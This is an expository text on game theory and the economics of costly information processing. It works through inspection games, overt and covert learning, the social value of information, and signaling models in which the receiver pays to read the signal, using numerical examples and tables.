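A higher reading cost only makes a lone reader read less, and it can lower her payoff by at most 2, the value of reading to her. In the game, a higher reading cost lowers the quality of the offer and leaves the reading rate unchanged. The receiver's payoff is $10 - 2c$, so each extra unit of reading cost lowers it by two units, one for the reading and one for the worse offers. The seller's payoff is $w - k$ whatever the reading cost.

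When reading costs 1, B passes 90% of the time. If the cost rises to 2, reading still saves the buyer only 1 on average, so she stops. The seller notices that nobody is checking and makes fewer repairs. Once B passes less than 80% of the time, reading is worth its new cost and she starts again. An observer who later found the reading rate unchanged might conclude that the higher cost had no effect, even though B now passes less often.

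Like a lone reader who processes partially, the receiver reads only some of the time, but for a different reason. A lone reader with a constant cost per unit of effort either always reads or never does. The receiver also has a constant cost, but she reads a quarter of the time because reading more or less often would change what the seller does. On any given day, she does no better by reading than by accepting unread. She would do much better if she could commit to reading slightly more than a quarter of the time and accepting the rest unread. The seller would then always make the repair, and at $c = 2$ she would get about 9.5 instead of 6. But once B always passes, she has no reason to keep that commitment, and the seller knows it.

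The game has two other equilibria. In the first, the seller never makes the repair and the receiver rejects without reading. *Signaling with Costly Acquisition of Signals* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2014) finds a similar coordination failure, in which the receiver does not look because all the senders choose the same signal, and they all choose the least costly one because she does not look. In the second, the receiver mixes between reading and rejecting, and B passes with probability only $c/10$. This equilibrium is unstable, because if she reads slightly more often than $k/w$, he prefers to make every repair, which makes reading still more attractive and moves them both further away. So the claim that a higher reading cost lowers quality holds for the equilibrium in which the receiver accepts the offers she does not check. The reading cost does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

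### Speeding drivers and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis worked out the same logic for law enforcement in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He contrasts going out without an umbrella when it may rain with speeding when the police may be near. Rain does not depend on who goes out, but the police patrol more when drivers speed more, and drivers speed less when the police patrol more. He calls treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint.

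Tsebelis's best-known result is that a heavier penalty for speeding does not change how often people speed in equilibrium, but reduces how often police patrol. The same holds in the seller game. If the seller is fined an extra 4 whenever a reader catches a failed B, the seller's indifference condition becomes $w - k = (1-r)w - 4r$. With $k = 1$ and $w = 4$, the reading rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, and quality does not change. Tsebelis concludes that reducing violations requires changing the enforcers' payoffs, which in the seller game means making the report easier to read.

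His evidence is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with penalties having no effect, but also with an effect that researchers had not managed to measure. The theorem also covers only changes that leave both sides mixing between the same options, and a large enough change can end that, as a reading cost above 5 does in the seller game. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats the irrelevance of penalties as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, and uses evolutionary game theory in finite populations to resolve it.

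### Is a game just a decision with a different signal structure?

At a reading cost of 2, the receiver in the game faces an 80% chance that B passes, exactly like the lone reader. That suggests a general claim, that strategic models of processing are individual models with a particular signal structure plugged in. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. In equilibrium, each player chooses a best response to the other players' strategies, which she takes as fixed.
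2. Those strategies, together with any chance events, determine how likely each state and each signal is. Where her payoff depends on what others do, their actions can count as part of the state.
3. Someone with a prior, a signal structure, payoffs and a cost of processing faces an individual decision.
4. So a strategic model is an individual model with a different signal structure.

Tsebelis seems to reject premise 1, but his argument does not refute it. He argues that a player cannot replace a rational opponent with a probability that is independent of the player's own acts. That is right about drivers as a group over time, but one driver's decision to speed this morning does not move the patrol car. In the equilibrium Tsebelis computes, each side does best against a fixed frequency of the other's acts. His warning applies to predictions about what happens when payoffs change.

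Premise 2 has a gap when no seller ever sends a certain signal in equilibrium. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so it doesn't determine what a buyer who sees that signal should believe. An equilibrium may depend on that belief, which has no counterpart in the individual model.

Premise 3 holds if her learning is covert, meaning that the other players do not see it before they act. If they do see it, her learning is overt and changes how they treat her. An individual model can represent this only by adding a reward or penalty for looking, and the game determines how large it is.

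The main objection is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. In the individual model, the analyst can change the cost of reading while holding the signal structure fixed, but in the game the structure responds to the cost. Suppose a researcher observes the game at a reading cost of 2, sees that B passes 80% of the time, and assumes that this rate is fixed. She predicts that if the cost halves, the receiver will read every time and get a payoff of 7. In fact, the receiver still reads a quarter of the time, B passes more often, and the receiver's payoff is 8. If the cost doubles instead, the researcher predicts a payoff of 6, but the receiver gets 2.

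Defenders of the claim can correctly reply that at any given equilibrium the receiver's problem is the same. Everything known about a lone processor, from the choice rule of Matějka and McKay to Caplin and Dean's tests, therefore applies to a covert learner in a game as long as the data come from one equilibrium. But the individual model cannot predict the effect of a change in costs, and it does not fully describe behaviour even at a single equilibrium. At a cost of 2 the receiver is indifferent between reading and accepting, so her own problem allows any reading rate from zero to one. The seller's problem fixes the rate at a quarter. One could write into the individual model a signal structure that varies with the cost in the right way, but finding that structure requires solving the game.

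### An employer's attention and workers' effort

In labour markets, employers study workers who are deciding how hard to work. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2023) models an employer who must promote one of two initially identical workers, Michael and Wendy. Each can pay a cost to raise their chance of being productive. The employer cannot see whether they are productive but can learn about it at a cost proportional to the mutual information between their productivity and what he learns.

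When attention is easy for the employer, the only equilibrium is impartial. He studies both workers fairly, and both work hard. When attention is very difficult, the only equilibrium is again impartial, but he learns so little that neither worker finds effort worthwhile. In between, there is also a discriminatory equilibrium, in which Michael works hard because he expects to be rewarded and Wendy does not because she expects to be overlooked. The employer correctly expects this, so he mostly checks whether Wendy has produced an outstanding result and otherwise promotes Michael.

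The employer can strictly prefer this discriminatory outcome. Ranking two equally unmotivated workers takes him time and effort. With one motivated worker and one he can safely ignore, he gets more output and has less to study. Kenneth Arrow traced such discrimination to self-fulfilling expectations, and Edmund Phelps traced it to employers having better information about one group than another. In this model, the employer creates the difference in information himself by choosing whom to study, and his expectations and information sustain each other. There is no discriminatory equilibrium if attention takes no effort, or almost none.

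In the model, a quota that gives both groups the same chance of promotion leaves only impartial equilibria, while a subsidy for promoting the disadvantaged group never produces equal treatment. Discrimination is absent when attention takes little effort and when it takes a great deal, so training that makes managers somewhat more attentive could reduce or increase it, depending on where they start.

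The model's cost of attention calls for caution because it has a property that Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini objected to. The same scrutiny costs less for someone who is surer beforehand of what he will find, so unequal effort itself lowers the employer's cost of checking.

### Overt and covert learning

A card game shows why it matters who knows that a player has learned something. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, credit the game to Bruno Bassan and his co-authors. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player announces a guess, and the second hears it before guessing. If they name the same colour, each gets \$2. If they differ, the one who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing.

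When neither has seen the card, the second player always names the other colour, since half a chance of \$6 beats a sure \$2. Each expects \$3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets \$2. The remaining cases follow from the same payoffs:

| Who has seen the card | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | \$3 | \$3 |
| The first player, and the second knows it | \$2 | \$2 |
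| The first player, in secret | \$6 | \$0 |
| The second player | \$1 | \$4 |
| Both | \$2 | \$2 |

If the second player knows that the first has seen the card, she copies his guess. He then earns \$2, instead of the \$6 he would have earned by looking in secret. He would pay up to \$1 to refuse a look, as long as she could see him refuse. This kind of deliberate ignorance is not irrational. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show with examples that information can help both players, help only the one who gets it, help only the one who does not, or hurt both.

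But she can't rely on his word that he hasn't looked, because he gains by looking in secret whenever she believes him. Suppose he can peek covertly at a cost of $c$ dollars, less than 3, and that when he hasn't peeked he is equally likely to name either colour. In equilibrium he peeks one time in three, which makes his guess right two times in three and leaves her indifferent between copying and opposing him. She opposes him with probability $c/3$, just often enough to make peeking worth its cost. His expected payoff is then $2 + c/3$ dollars. A higher cost of learning makes him better off because it makes his ignorance believable, whereas it never helps someone deciding alone.

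The same difference affects people who gather evidence to persuade others. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which a sender and a receiver both start out believing that a claim has a 1/4 chance of being true. The sender earns 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 0.4 and 3 if it reaches 0.8. She can design any study of the claim, and she can show a certificate if the study leaves her own belief at 0.5 or higher. If the receiver can see the study's design, she chooses a study that leaves her belief at either 0 or 0.8. It reaches 0.8 with probability 5/16, so her expected payoff is about 0.94.

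This fails if the sender's learning is covert. The receiver would still believe 0.8 on seeing a certificate, so the sender would secretly run a looser study that reaches only 0.5, earn the certificate half the time, and expect 1.5. The receiver anticipates this and reads every certificate as meaning 0.5, the least it can mean, so the sender expects only 0.5. A stricter certificate that required a belief of 0.9 would raise her payoff to about 0.83, because the receiver would have to believe 0.9 on seeing it. Being able to prove more can also hurt her if none of the available proofs improves on saying nothing, because a receiver who knows she could have proved good news no longer believes her when she claims to have found nothing.

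*Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) studies an expert who pays for a number of trials and then advises a decision maker whose interests differ slightly from his. She never sees the results of the trials. In the overt case she sees how many he ran, and in the covert case she doesn't see that either. In both cases, he may run more trials than she would have paid for herself. In the overt case, she can ignore his advice if he ran too few, much as an American judge can exclude an expert witness who has not done enough work. In the covert case, he has a weaker incentive to run the number she expects, which is that their equilibrium advice is fitted to that number. For example, a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy" suits an analyst who knows a certain amount, and is less useful to one who knows more or less. If the difference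 in interests is small, her decisions can be better than if she had done the research herself.

Seeing another player's move can hurt as well. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good at a price of 1 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 1/2 and the second's best response is to produce 1/4. The second firm then earns only 1/16, so it would rather be unable to see the first firm's output. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which some small reduction in a player's information raises her expected payoff. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) cite Esther Gal-Or's result that a market leader may be worse off with information that a follower can infer from the leader's actions. The first card player has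 the same problem.

### News that destroys insurance

In these games the harm comes from one player's reaction to what another knows. Public news can also do harm, even if it gives nobody an advantage. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that cautious people about to trade would pay someone who knew the future to keep quiet about it.

Suppose that one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing. Each is equally likely to be the lucky one, and each values a harvest of $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$. If they agree to split the harvest before anyone knows who will be lucky, each has 50 for certain and a utility of $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.07. But if both hear a reliable forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is therefore $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as from a certain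 harvest of 25. Although the forecast is accurate and free, each farmer would give up as much as half of an assured 50 to prevent it.

The forecast does no harm if it arrives after they have signed. Hirshleifer thought this timing was more realistic, since trading and news are both more or less continuous. He also limited the argument to cases where people can only exchange what they have. If they could plant a different crop after learning the weather, public news would improve production, and that gain would have to be weighed against the lost insurance.

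The farmers can be better off when the forecast takes effort to process. Suppose it is published but takes effort to understand, and neither farmer can tell whether the other has studied it. A farmer who studies it signs if he is going to have nothing and refuses if he is going to have 100. If the other signs regardless, this gives him an expected utility of $(7.07 + 10)/2$, about 8.54, which is 1.46 more than he gets without studying. If the effort lowers his utility by more than 1.46, neither farmer studies the forecast and both keep their 7.07. If it takes no effort, both study it, the lucky one always refuses, and each is back at an expected utility of 5.

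Hirshleifer's numerical example shows the opposite temptation, to learn too much. Everyone in a community has the same 100 units of corn now and will have 200 later with probability 0.6 or 80 with probability 0.4. Public news about the later amount is worth nothing, because prices adjust and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway. But one person who learns it alone can trade at the old prices, which raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If she also speculates and then publishes what she knows, it rises to 10.88. Her gain comes from her neighbours, so people may spend real resources on acquiring and reading information that is worth nothing to them as a group.

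### When more information is sure to help

Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone deciding alone (Good's theorem). To get a similar guarantee in a game, theorists have had to restrict either the players' payoffs or what the other players know.

The simplest case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that such games have only one equilibrium payoff and that more information can never reduce it for the player who receives it. This is because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player her payoff whatever her opponent does. After learning more, she can still play her old strategy and keep that guarantee, even if her opponent knows that she has learned.

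Marcin Pęski found the exact condition under which one information structure is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended it to games with infinitely many possible signals and actions. Roughly, the player must know at least as much as before, and her opponent must know no more. If the players' signals are independent given the state, both comparisons use Blackwell's criterion, under which one signal is at least as informative as another if the second is a garbling of the first. The result doesn't cover the card game or the farmers' bargain, which aren't zero-sum because the players' choices can change their total payoff.

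Shared interests also guarantee that more information won't make the best equilibrium worse for any player. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) considers games with one combination of payoffs that is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. A team whose members all want the same thing meets this condition, and so does a lone decider, so Blackwell's comparison is a special case. Conversely, whenever a set of possible payoffs lacks such a best combination, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Even for a team, the theorem guarantees only that the best outcome is an equilibrium, and well-informed members may still settle on a worse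 one.

Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, instead compare two players in the same game. The players want to coordinate but have slightly different information about what coordination is worth. In the only equilibrium, the better-informed player can earn less than his rival. He knows more about the payoffs but may be less sure of what the rival will do.

The remaining guarantee restricts what the other players know. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the standard examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is informed and one in which everyone knows that he is not. He argues for a comparison within a single larger game in which the other players' information, including their information about the player, stays the same. A player whose information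 improves in that sense cannot be worse off. In the card game, the first player would sometimes get a look without the second player being able to tell when. If this happens rarely, she goes on opposing him, and he expects \$6 when he has looked and \$3 when he has not. When she knows he has looked, he gets only \$2, and on Neyman's account the loss comes from her knowledge rather than his.

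## Costly signals that are also costly to read

The seller in the last section paid to make his offer better. People also pay for things because of what others will conclude from them. The standard model of this is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. A worker knows how productive he is, but an employer does not. Schooling takes less effort or money for a productive worker than for an unproductive one, so a diploma can be worth getting only for productive workers. Employers will then pay more to someone who has one, even if he learned nothing useful at school. In a separating equilibrium, workers of different productivity choose different schooling, and in a pooling equilibrium they all choose the same.

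Spence's employers learn each worker's schooling for free. Bilancini and Boncinelli study what happens when they have to pay to find out.

### An employer and two foreign schools

In Bilancini and Boncinelli's example, a worker has come from abroad, where he attended either a good school or a bad one. A productive worker produces 2 and a less productive one produces 1. The good school costs a productive worker 1 and a less productive one 2, while the bad school costs them 0.5 and 1. The employer knows neither school. To learn which one he attended and what attending it involved, she must spend $c$ on tracking down records, having them translated and thinking about them. Bilancini and Boncinelli call this acquiring the signal, though it includes processing it. If she does not spend $c$, his wage cannot depend on his school.

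They leave the employer's side of the example open, so some numbers help. Suppose 40% of workers are productive, and the employer wants to pay each worker what he produces and loses the square of any error. If she knows nothing about a worker, she pays him the average, 1.4, and loses 0.24 on average. Two outcomes are then possible:

| | Everyone attends the bad school, employer does not check | Productive workers attend the good school, employer checks |
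|---|---|---|
| Productive worker gets | 0.9 | 1 |
| Less productive worker gets | 0.4 | 0 |
| Employer gets | −0.24 | −c |

At any positive cost of checking, there is an equilibrium in which workers choose the bad school and employers don't check. A worker who switched to the good school would pay more and earn the same wage. An employer who checked would pay $c$ to confirm that the worker went to the bad school, as she already expected. This is the same kind of coordination failure as in the seller game.

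The separating outcome is an equilibrium only if $c$ is at most 0.24. The workers' incentives are the same as in Spence's model, because the employer reads everything. A productive worker gets 1 from the good school and would get 0.5 from the bad one. A less productive worker gets 0 from either, so he has no reason to imitate. Unlike Spence's employers, this employer can skip checking and pay everyone 1.4, which would save her $c$ but lose her the 0.24 that the information is worth. If 90% of workers were productive, the information would be worth only 0.09, and a checking cost of 0.1 would end separation.

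Separation can be the worse outcome. The payoffs in the table, with workers weighted by their numbers, add up to 0.36 without checking and $0.4 - c$ with it. When $c$ is between 0.04 and 0.24, separation can persist although the unread outcome has the larger total. In their general model, Bilancini and Boncinelli show that the unread outcome always has at least as large a total as any other equilibrium once the reading cost is high enough.

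### Why everyone cannot pool on a dearer school

When reading the signal is free, Spence's model usually has many pooling equilibria, including some in which everyone wastes money. Suppose there is also a middling school that costs a productive worker 0.6 and a less productive one 1.2. If everyone attends it and earns 1.4, and the employer would pay only 1 to anyone from another school, then productive workers net 0.8, less productive ones net 0.2, and nobody could do better elsewhere.

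A cost of reading, however small, destroys this equilibrium:

1. If everyone attends the middling school, the employer learns nothing by checking, so she stops.
2. Once she has stopped, she cannot pay less to someone from the bad school, because she does not know who he is.
3. Every worker then saves money by switching to the bad school.

The same reasoning rules out pooling on any signal except the cheapest. Bilancini and Boncinelli prove this for any finite number of types, provided that all types prefer to spend less on the signal and that spending more hurts better types less. The effect of reading costs is therefore discontinuous at zero. As $c$ shrinks to zero, the separating equilibria approach those of Spence's model, but the pooling equilibria do not, because the wasteful ones exist only when $c = 0$.

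Bilancini and Boncinelli consider only pure strategies. If players can randomize, the two-school example has a third equilibrium. At $c = 0.1$, 54% of productive workers attend the good school and the employer checks 65% of the time. This equilibrium is unstable for the same reason as the seller-game equilibrium in which the receiver mixes between reading and rejecting.

### Tests that depend on surprise

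When a game has several equilibria, game theorists use extra tests, called refinements, to discard the implausible ones. In signaling games, these tests usually concern what the receiver should believe after a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, since Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs in that case.

The best known is the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Suppose that reading is free, everyone attends the bad school for a wage of 1.4, and a worker from the good school appears. The criterion requires the employer to rule out any type who could not have gained by switching schools, even at the highest wage she would pay. A less productive worker gets 0.4 by pooling and could get at most $2 - 2 = 0$ from the good school. A productive worker gets 0.9 by pooling and could get 1. The employer should therefore conclude that the worker from the good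 school is productive and pay him 2. Productive workers will then leave the bad school, so the criterion eliminates pooling.

When reading is costly and the employer isn't checking, the argument does not apply. A productive worker who goes to the good school gets the same 1.4 as everyone else, because the employer never learns which school she chose. The employer would be surprised only if the worker chose the more expensive school for no gain and the employer also checked for no reason. Bilancini and Boncinelli show that the equilibrium without checking therefore survives every refinement that works by restricting beliefs after surprising signals. They list about half a dozen, including D1, which attributes a surprising signal to the types with the most to gain from sending it.

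These tests still work on separating equilibria, because there the employer reads the signal and can notice an unexpected one. If schools come in many grades, for example, the tests rule out separating equilibria in which productive workers spend more than they need to stand out. That leaves the separating equilibrium with the least spending and the equilibrium in which the employer doesn't read the signal. Applied economists often assume the first, and Bilancini and Boncinelli argue that the second deserves as much attention. Their theorems show that the standard reasons for dismissing it fail once reading has a cost, but not that people will end up there.

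The published version (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2018) adds a different test, in which players occasionally make mistakes. Its strictest form, called truly perfect equilibrium, requires both players' strategies to stay optimal against every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes. The unread equilibrium passes, because the benefits of schooling and checking shrink toward zero as mistakes become rarer, but their costs do not.

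The unread equilibrium exists however small the checking cost, but the smaller the cost, the fewer mistakes it takes to break it. If productive workers sometimes attend the good school by mistake, an employer whose checking cost is 0.01 starts checking when about 7% of them do so. At a cost of 0.001, 0.7% is enough.

### Inviting the employer to read

Perhaps a productive worker could tell the employer that his schooling is worth examining. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, the sender can add a second costly signal, such as an expensive envelope for his application.

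If only productive workers use the expensive envelope and the employer notices it, she already knows who is productive. She then has no reason to check the school, so productive workers go to the bad one. The envelope replaces the school as the signal instead of prompting the employer to check the school. Even this works only if noticing the envelope takes no effort and an expensive envelope is relatively cheaper for productive workers, as Spence's argument requires of any signal. If noticing takes any effort, there is again an equilibrium in which everyone uses a plain envelope and attends the bad school, and the employer ignores both the envelope and the school.

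### Reading with some probability

In another extension, the employer chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1 and learns the whole signal with probability $e$, as in the model of reading everything some of the time. Being able to choose a very small effort does not help. If everyone attends the bad school, she gains nothing from reading the whole signal, so she also gains nothing from a small chance of reading it. She chooses $e = 0$, and workers then have no reason to attend the good school.

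Effort does affect when separation is possible. Suppose the employer checks with probability $e$ at a cost of $ke^2$, and productive workers attend the good school. Checking is worth 0.24 to her, so her best effort is $0.12/k$. A worker from the good school earns 1 more than one from the bad school if she checks and the same if she doesn't, so the good school raises his expected wage by $e$. Attending it costs a productive worker an extra 0.5, so he does so only if $e$ is at least 0.5. At $k = 0.2$, she checks 60% of the time and the workers separate. At $k = 0.3$, she would check 40% of the time if the workers kept separating. A lone decider facing a fixed signal structure would check at that rate and gain from it. Here, productive workers stop attending the good school, which leaves the employer nothing to check.

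The published version also sketches a variant in which the employer always gets a blurred impression of the worker's school and can pay to make it more precise. The equilibrium in which she doesn't pay to read the signal survives here too. When every worker attends the same school, a more precise impression is worth nothing to her, and if she buys no precision, no worker can influence what she thinks.

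### Blur that nobody chose

A signal can also be blurred before it reaches the receiver, as when a message arrives over a bad line. *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2014) studies this case. The receiver always looks at the signal, at no cost, but what she sees differs from what the sender sent by a random error. Because an error could have produced any signal, she never sees one she had thought impossible.

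In their example, a sender of type 1 or 2 chooses a message $m$ between 0 and 1, which costs him $m$ divided by his type. The receiver tries to match her action to his type. Suppose the types are equally likely, type 1 sends 0, type 2 sends 1, and the receiver reads the message with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading above 0.5 then indicates type 2. If type 2 sends 0.9 instead, he saves 0.05, and the chance of a reading below 0.5 rises only to about 3 in 100,000. A receiver who expected 0 or 1 could punish him for sending 0.9 if there were no noise, but with noise she attributes the difference to error. The smaller the noise, the safer it is to send slightly less. So for any plan in which some type sends a positive message, that type gains by sending less once the noise is small enough, which leaves only the outcome in which both types send 0.

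The unread equilibrium also exists here, but for a different reason. When reading is costly, separation is an equilibrium too if the cost is low, whereas small noise eliminates separation even though the receiver reads everything at no cost.

This second result depends more on the details. Bilancini and Boncinelli require the same pair of strategies to be an equilibrium at every small level of noise, which excludes equilibria that shift as the noise shrinks. They also point out that Hans Carlsson and Sudipto Dasgupta (1997) found that some separation survives when the receiver has only two actions. With two actions, a small cut in the message can change the receiver's decision, so the sender can no longer make one safely. Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, compare a signaling game with random signals to one without. With random signals,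 the game has a single equilibrium, which is separating, and laboratory subjects signaled more. Jeitschko and Normann did not study what happens as the noise vanishes.

More recent work supports the warning that clearer signals can be worse. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, model someone who approves or rejects applicants based on a noisy test. When the test is already precise, making it more precise makes her decisions less accurate, because more low-quality applicants find it worthwhile to work for a good score.

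### Senders who like different things

In Spence's model, every worker prefers the cheaper school if employers don't read the signal. The equilibrium in which the signal goes unread depends on this shared preference, as a game by Cho and Kreps shows. Ann is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise a wimp. The surly type prefers beer for breakfast and the wimp prefers quiche. Bob wants to fight a duel with Ann only if she is a wimp. Ann gets 1 from her favourite breakfast and 2 from avoiding the duel, and Bob gets 1 for the right decision.

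If Bob sees Ann's breakfast for free, both types drink beer in some pooling equilibria and eat quiche in others. In the quiche equilibria, surly Ann accepts quiche because Bob would challenge anyone who drank beer, believing that a beer drinker was probably a wimp. In *Costly monitoring in signaling games* (Denti 2021), Bob must pay to learn what Ann had, for instance by bribing her roommate. If both types eat quiche, he has no reason to pay, so he cannot carry out the threat, and surly Ann switches to beer. The quiche equilibria therefore disappear at any positive cost.

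Pooling on beer cannot hold exactly either, since Bob would have no reason to pay to learn the breakfast, and an unobserved wimp would eat quiche. Suppose Bob can learn the breakfast for certain at a cost $c$ below 0.1. Surly Ann then always drinks beer, the wimp eats quiche with probability $10c$, and Bob pays to learn the breakfast half the time. At $c = 0.02$, one wimp in five eats quiche. As the cost shrinks to zero, this approaches the equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer, which the Intuitive Criterion also selects.

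A small reading cost preserves a pooling equilibrium in Spence's model in which the signal goes unread, but removes an implausible pooling equilibrium in Cho and Kreps's. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list costly observation, along with noise, as an alternative to refinements such as the Intuitive Criterion. It works as an alternative in Cho and Kreps's model, but in Spence's it will not get the employer to read the signal.

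Denti's general theorem implies that refinements are irrelevant to separating equilibria as well. His receiver can choose among many ways of looking, including any garbled version of an available one, and more informative ways always cost more, so she never pays to recognize a signal that nobody will send. In the example of the three schools, an employer who expects only the good and bad ones will choose a method that mistakes the middling school for either of the others. In a separating equilibrium, her method mistakes it for the good school at most one time in five, because otherwise less productive workers would start attending the middling school. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, by contrast, an employer who reads at all would recognize the middling school and have to decide what to infer about a worker who attended it.

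Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, replies to Denti by asking in which pooling equilibria the receiver really expects to learn nothing. He argues that when the monitoring cost is small enough, the game has an equilibrium close to any pooling equilibrium with a non-zero index. The index is a whole number that game theorists assign to equilibria, and an equilibrium with a non-zero index cannot vanish when the game changes slightly. Pooling on beer is an example, since a few wimps who eat quiche are enough to give Bob a reason to look at the signal.

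Bilancini and Boncinelli draw a lesson for regulators from the case where senders prefer different signals. Suppose companies would each choose a different amount of disclosure if nobody read it. Investors then learn something from the amounts, and reading may be worth the effort. If a regulator sets a minimum above every company's preferred level, they may all choose exactly the minimum. Investors then stop reading and know less, even though every company discloses more.

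### If the worker can see whether she reads

All these results assume that the sender acts without knowing whether the receiver will read. Suppose instead that the employer publicly commits to checking or not checking before the workers choose a school. If she won't check, every worker attends the bad school. If she will, they face Spence's original game, where the Intuitive Criterion eliminates pooling and the workers separate. She therefore commits to checking whenever $c$ is below 0.24, and the unread outcome disappears. The receiver in the seller game would also have gained by committing to read.

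An employer's commitment to check schools can affect a worker's choice only if he learns of it before he chooses. Bilancini and Boncinelli think that public commitment is realistic when reading means buying equipment or going to a particular place at a known time. An employer who hires an admissions officer to verify foreign diplomas, for example, has made a visible commitment. They think commitment is much less realistic when reading is a matter of attention, since no applicant can see how hard someone will think about his file. A promise to pay attention is not enough, because the employer would rather break it if everyone attends the bad school. Costs of attention therefore support the unread equilibrium better than costs of access do.

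### Explaining and listening

In the models so far, the sender bears the cost of the signal, but only the receiver's effort affects whether it is understood. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole 2004, published 2005) treats communication as joint work. The sender puts effort $x$ into explaining, the receiver puts effort $y$ into following, and she understands with probability $xy$. The efforts are complements, because a careful explanation helps more when the receiver listens closely, and neither effort achieves anything without the other. Zero effort on both sides is therefore always an equilibrium.

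The offer example, with its original gain and loss of 10, shows how Dewatripont and Tirole's model works. The sender earns a stake $s$ if the receiver accepts, and does not know whether the offer suits her. An effort $z > 0$ costs either party $1 + 2z^3$, including a set-up cost of 1. If there is an equilibrium with positive effort, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the parties reach the one with the most effort, which both prefer.

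| Chance the offer is good | Sender's stake | She understands | Receiver gets | Sender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 44% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 9 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 56% of the time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.51 | 10 | Never | 0.20 | 10 |

When the stake falls from 10 to 9, communication stops altogether because the sender can no longer recover his set-up cost, although the receiver would still have been willing to listen. When the chance of a good offer rises from 0.45 to 0.51, the receiver is worse off. She would now accept the offer without understanding it, so the sender doesn't explain it, since an explanation could only lead her to reject it.

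The receiver can accept a message unread only if she can act without understanding it, as a retail investor can when an analyst says "buy". Dewatripont and Tirole call such decisions supervisory. In an executive decision, she has to understand the message to carry it out, like a programmer learning a technique from a mentor. At a chance of 0.51, she would understand 72% of the time and get 1.46. The receiver may also rely on cues about the sender, such as his expertise or his interest in the outcome. A cue that makes him more credible usually leads him to explain more and her to listen more, until he is so credible that she accepts without reading.

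Dewatripont and Tirole can set aside the zero-effort equilibrium because both parties do better in the other equilibrium. That argument would not rule out the unread equilibrium in the school example, because less productive workers get 0.4 if nobody checks and 0 if the employer does. The sender's effort also conveys nothing by itself in their model, which therefore has no wasteful pooling for reading costs to remove.

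*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) extends their model to a receiver who divides limited attention among several topics. If she is already inclined to accept a proposal, an expert who wants her to accept it has reason to distract her from a topic that could change her mind. He may spend money promoting another topic that interests her or, if the law forces him to disclose the first, bury it among irrelevant details. Persson infers that disclosure rules may have to regulate format as well as content. Competition among experts doesn't necessarily help, because as it becomes cheaper to approach the receiver, more experts with weak proposals do so, until sorting through them is no longer worth her while and she picks at random.

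### Judging products by their packaging

A receiver may also see the signal for free but pay to learn the sender's true type. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2018), in *Signaling to analogical reasoners who can acquire costly information*, study a consumer who sees a product's packaging and can read the label carefully to learn its quality. Fancy packaging costs good and bad producers the same extra amount, so separation can't come from differences in signaling costs, as it does in Spence's model.

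The consumer shops in two markets with different prices. She knows which one she is in, but forms a single belief about each kind of packaging by averaging over both. Suppose a good product is worth 10 to her and a bad one nothing, and reading the label costs 1. Prices are 7 in one market and 3 in the other. Three quarters of products are in the expensive market, where 60% are good, and 40% are good in the cheap one. There is then an equilibrium like this:

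| | Expensive market | Cheap market |
|---|---|---|
| Fancy packaging | Good products; she reads the label and buys | Bad products; she buys without reading |
| Plain packaging | Bad products; she refuses without reading | Good products; she reads the label and buys |

Averaged over both markets, 75% of fancy products and 25% of plain ones are good. At a price of 7, a buyer finds a 75% chance of a good product worth investigating but too risky to accept unchecked. At a price of 3, she buys without investigating. Bad producers in the cheap market therefore pay for fancy packaging to avoid scrutiny, while good ones save the money because their products will pass inspection. Bilancini and Boncinelli call this reverse separation and show that it can occur in one market only if ordinary separation occurs in the other.

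Both the averaging and the costly label are necessary. If she kept separate beliefs for each market, fancy packaging in the expensive market would prove that a product was good, so she would stop reading the label and bad producers would copy the packaging. If she could not read the label, she would treat good and bad products in the same packaging alike, so producers with the same packaging costs would have no reason to choose different packaging.

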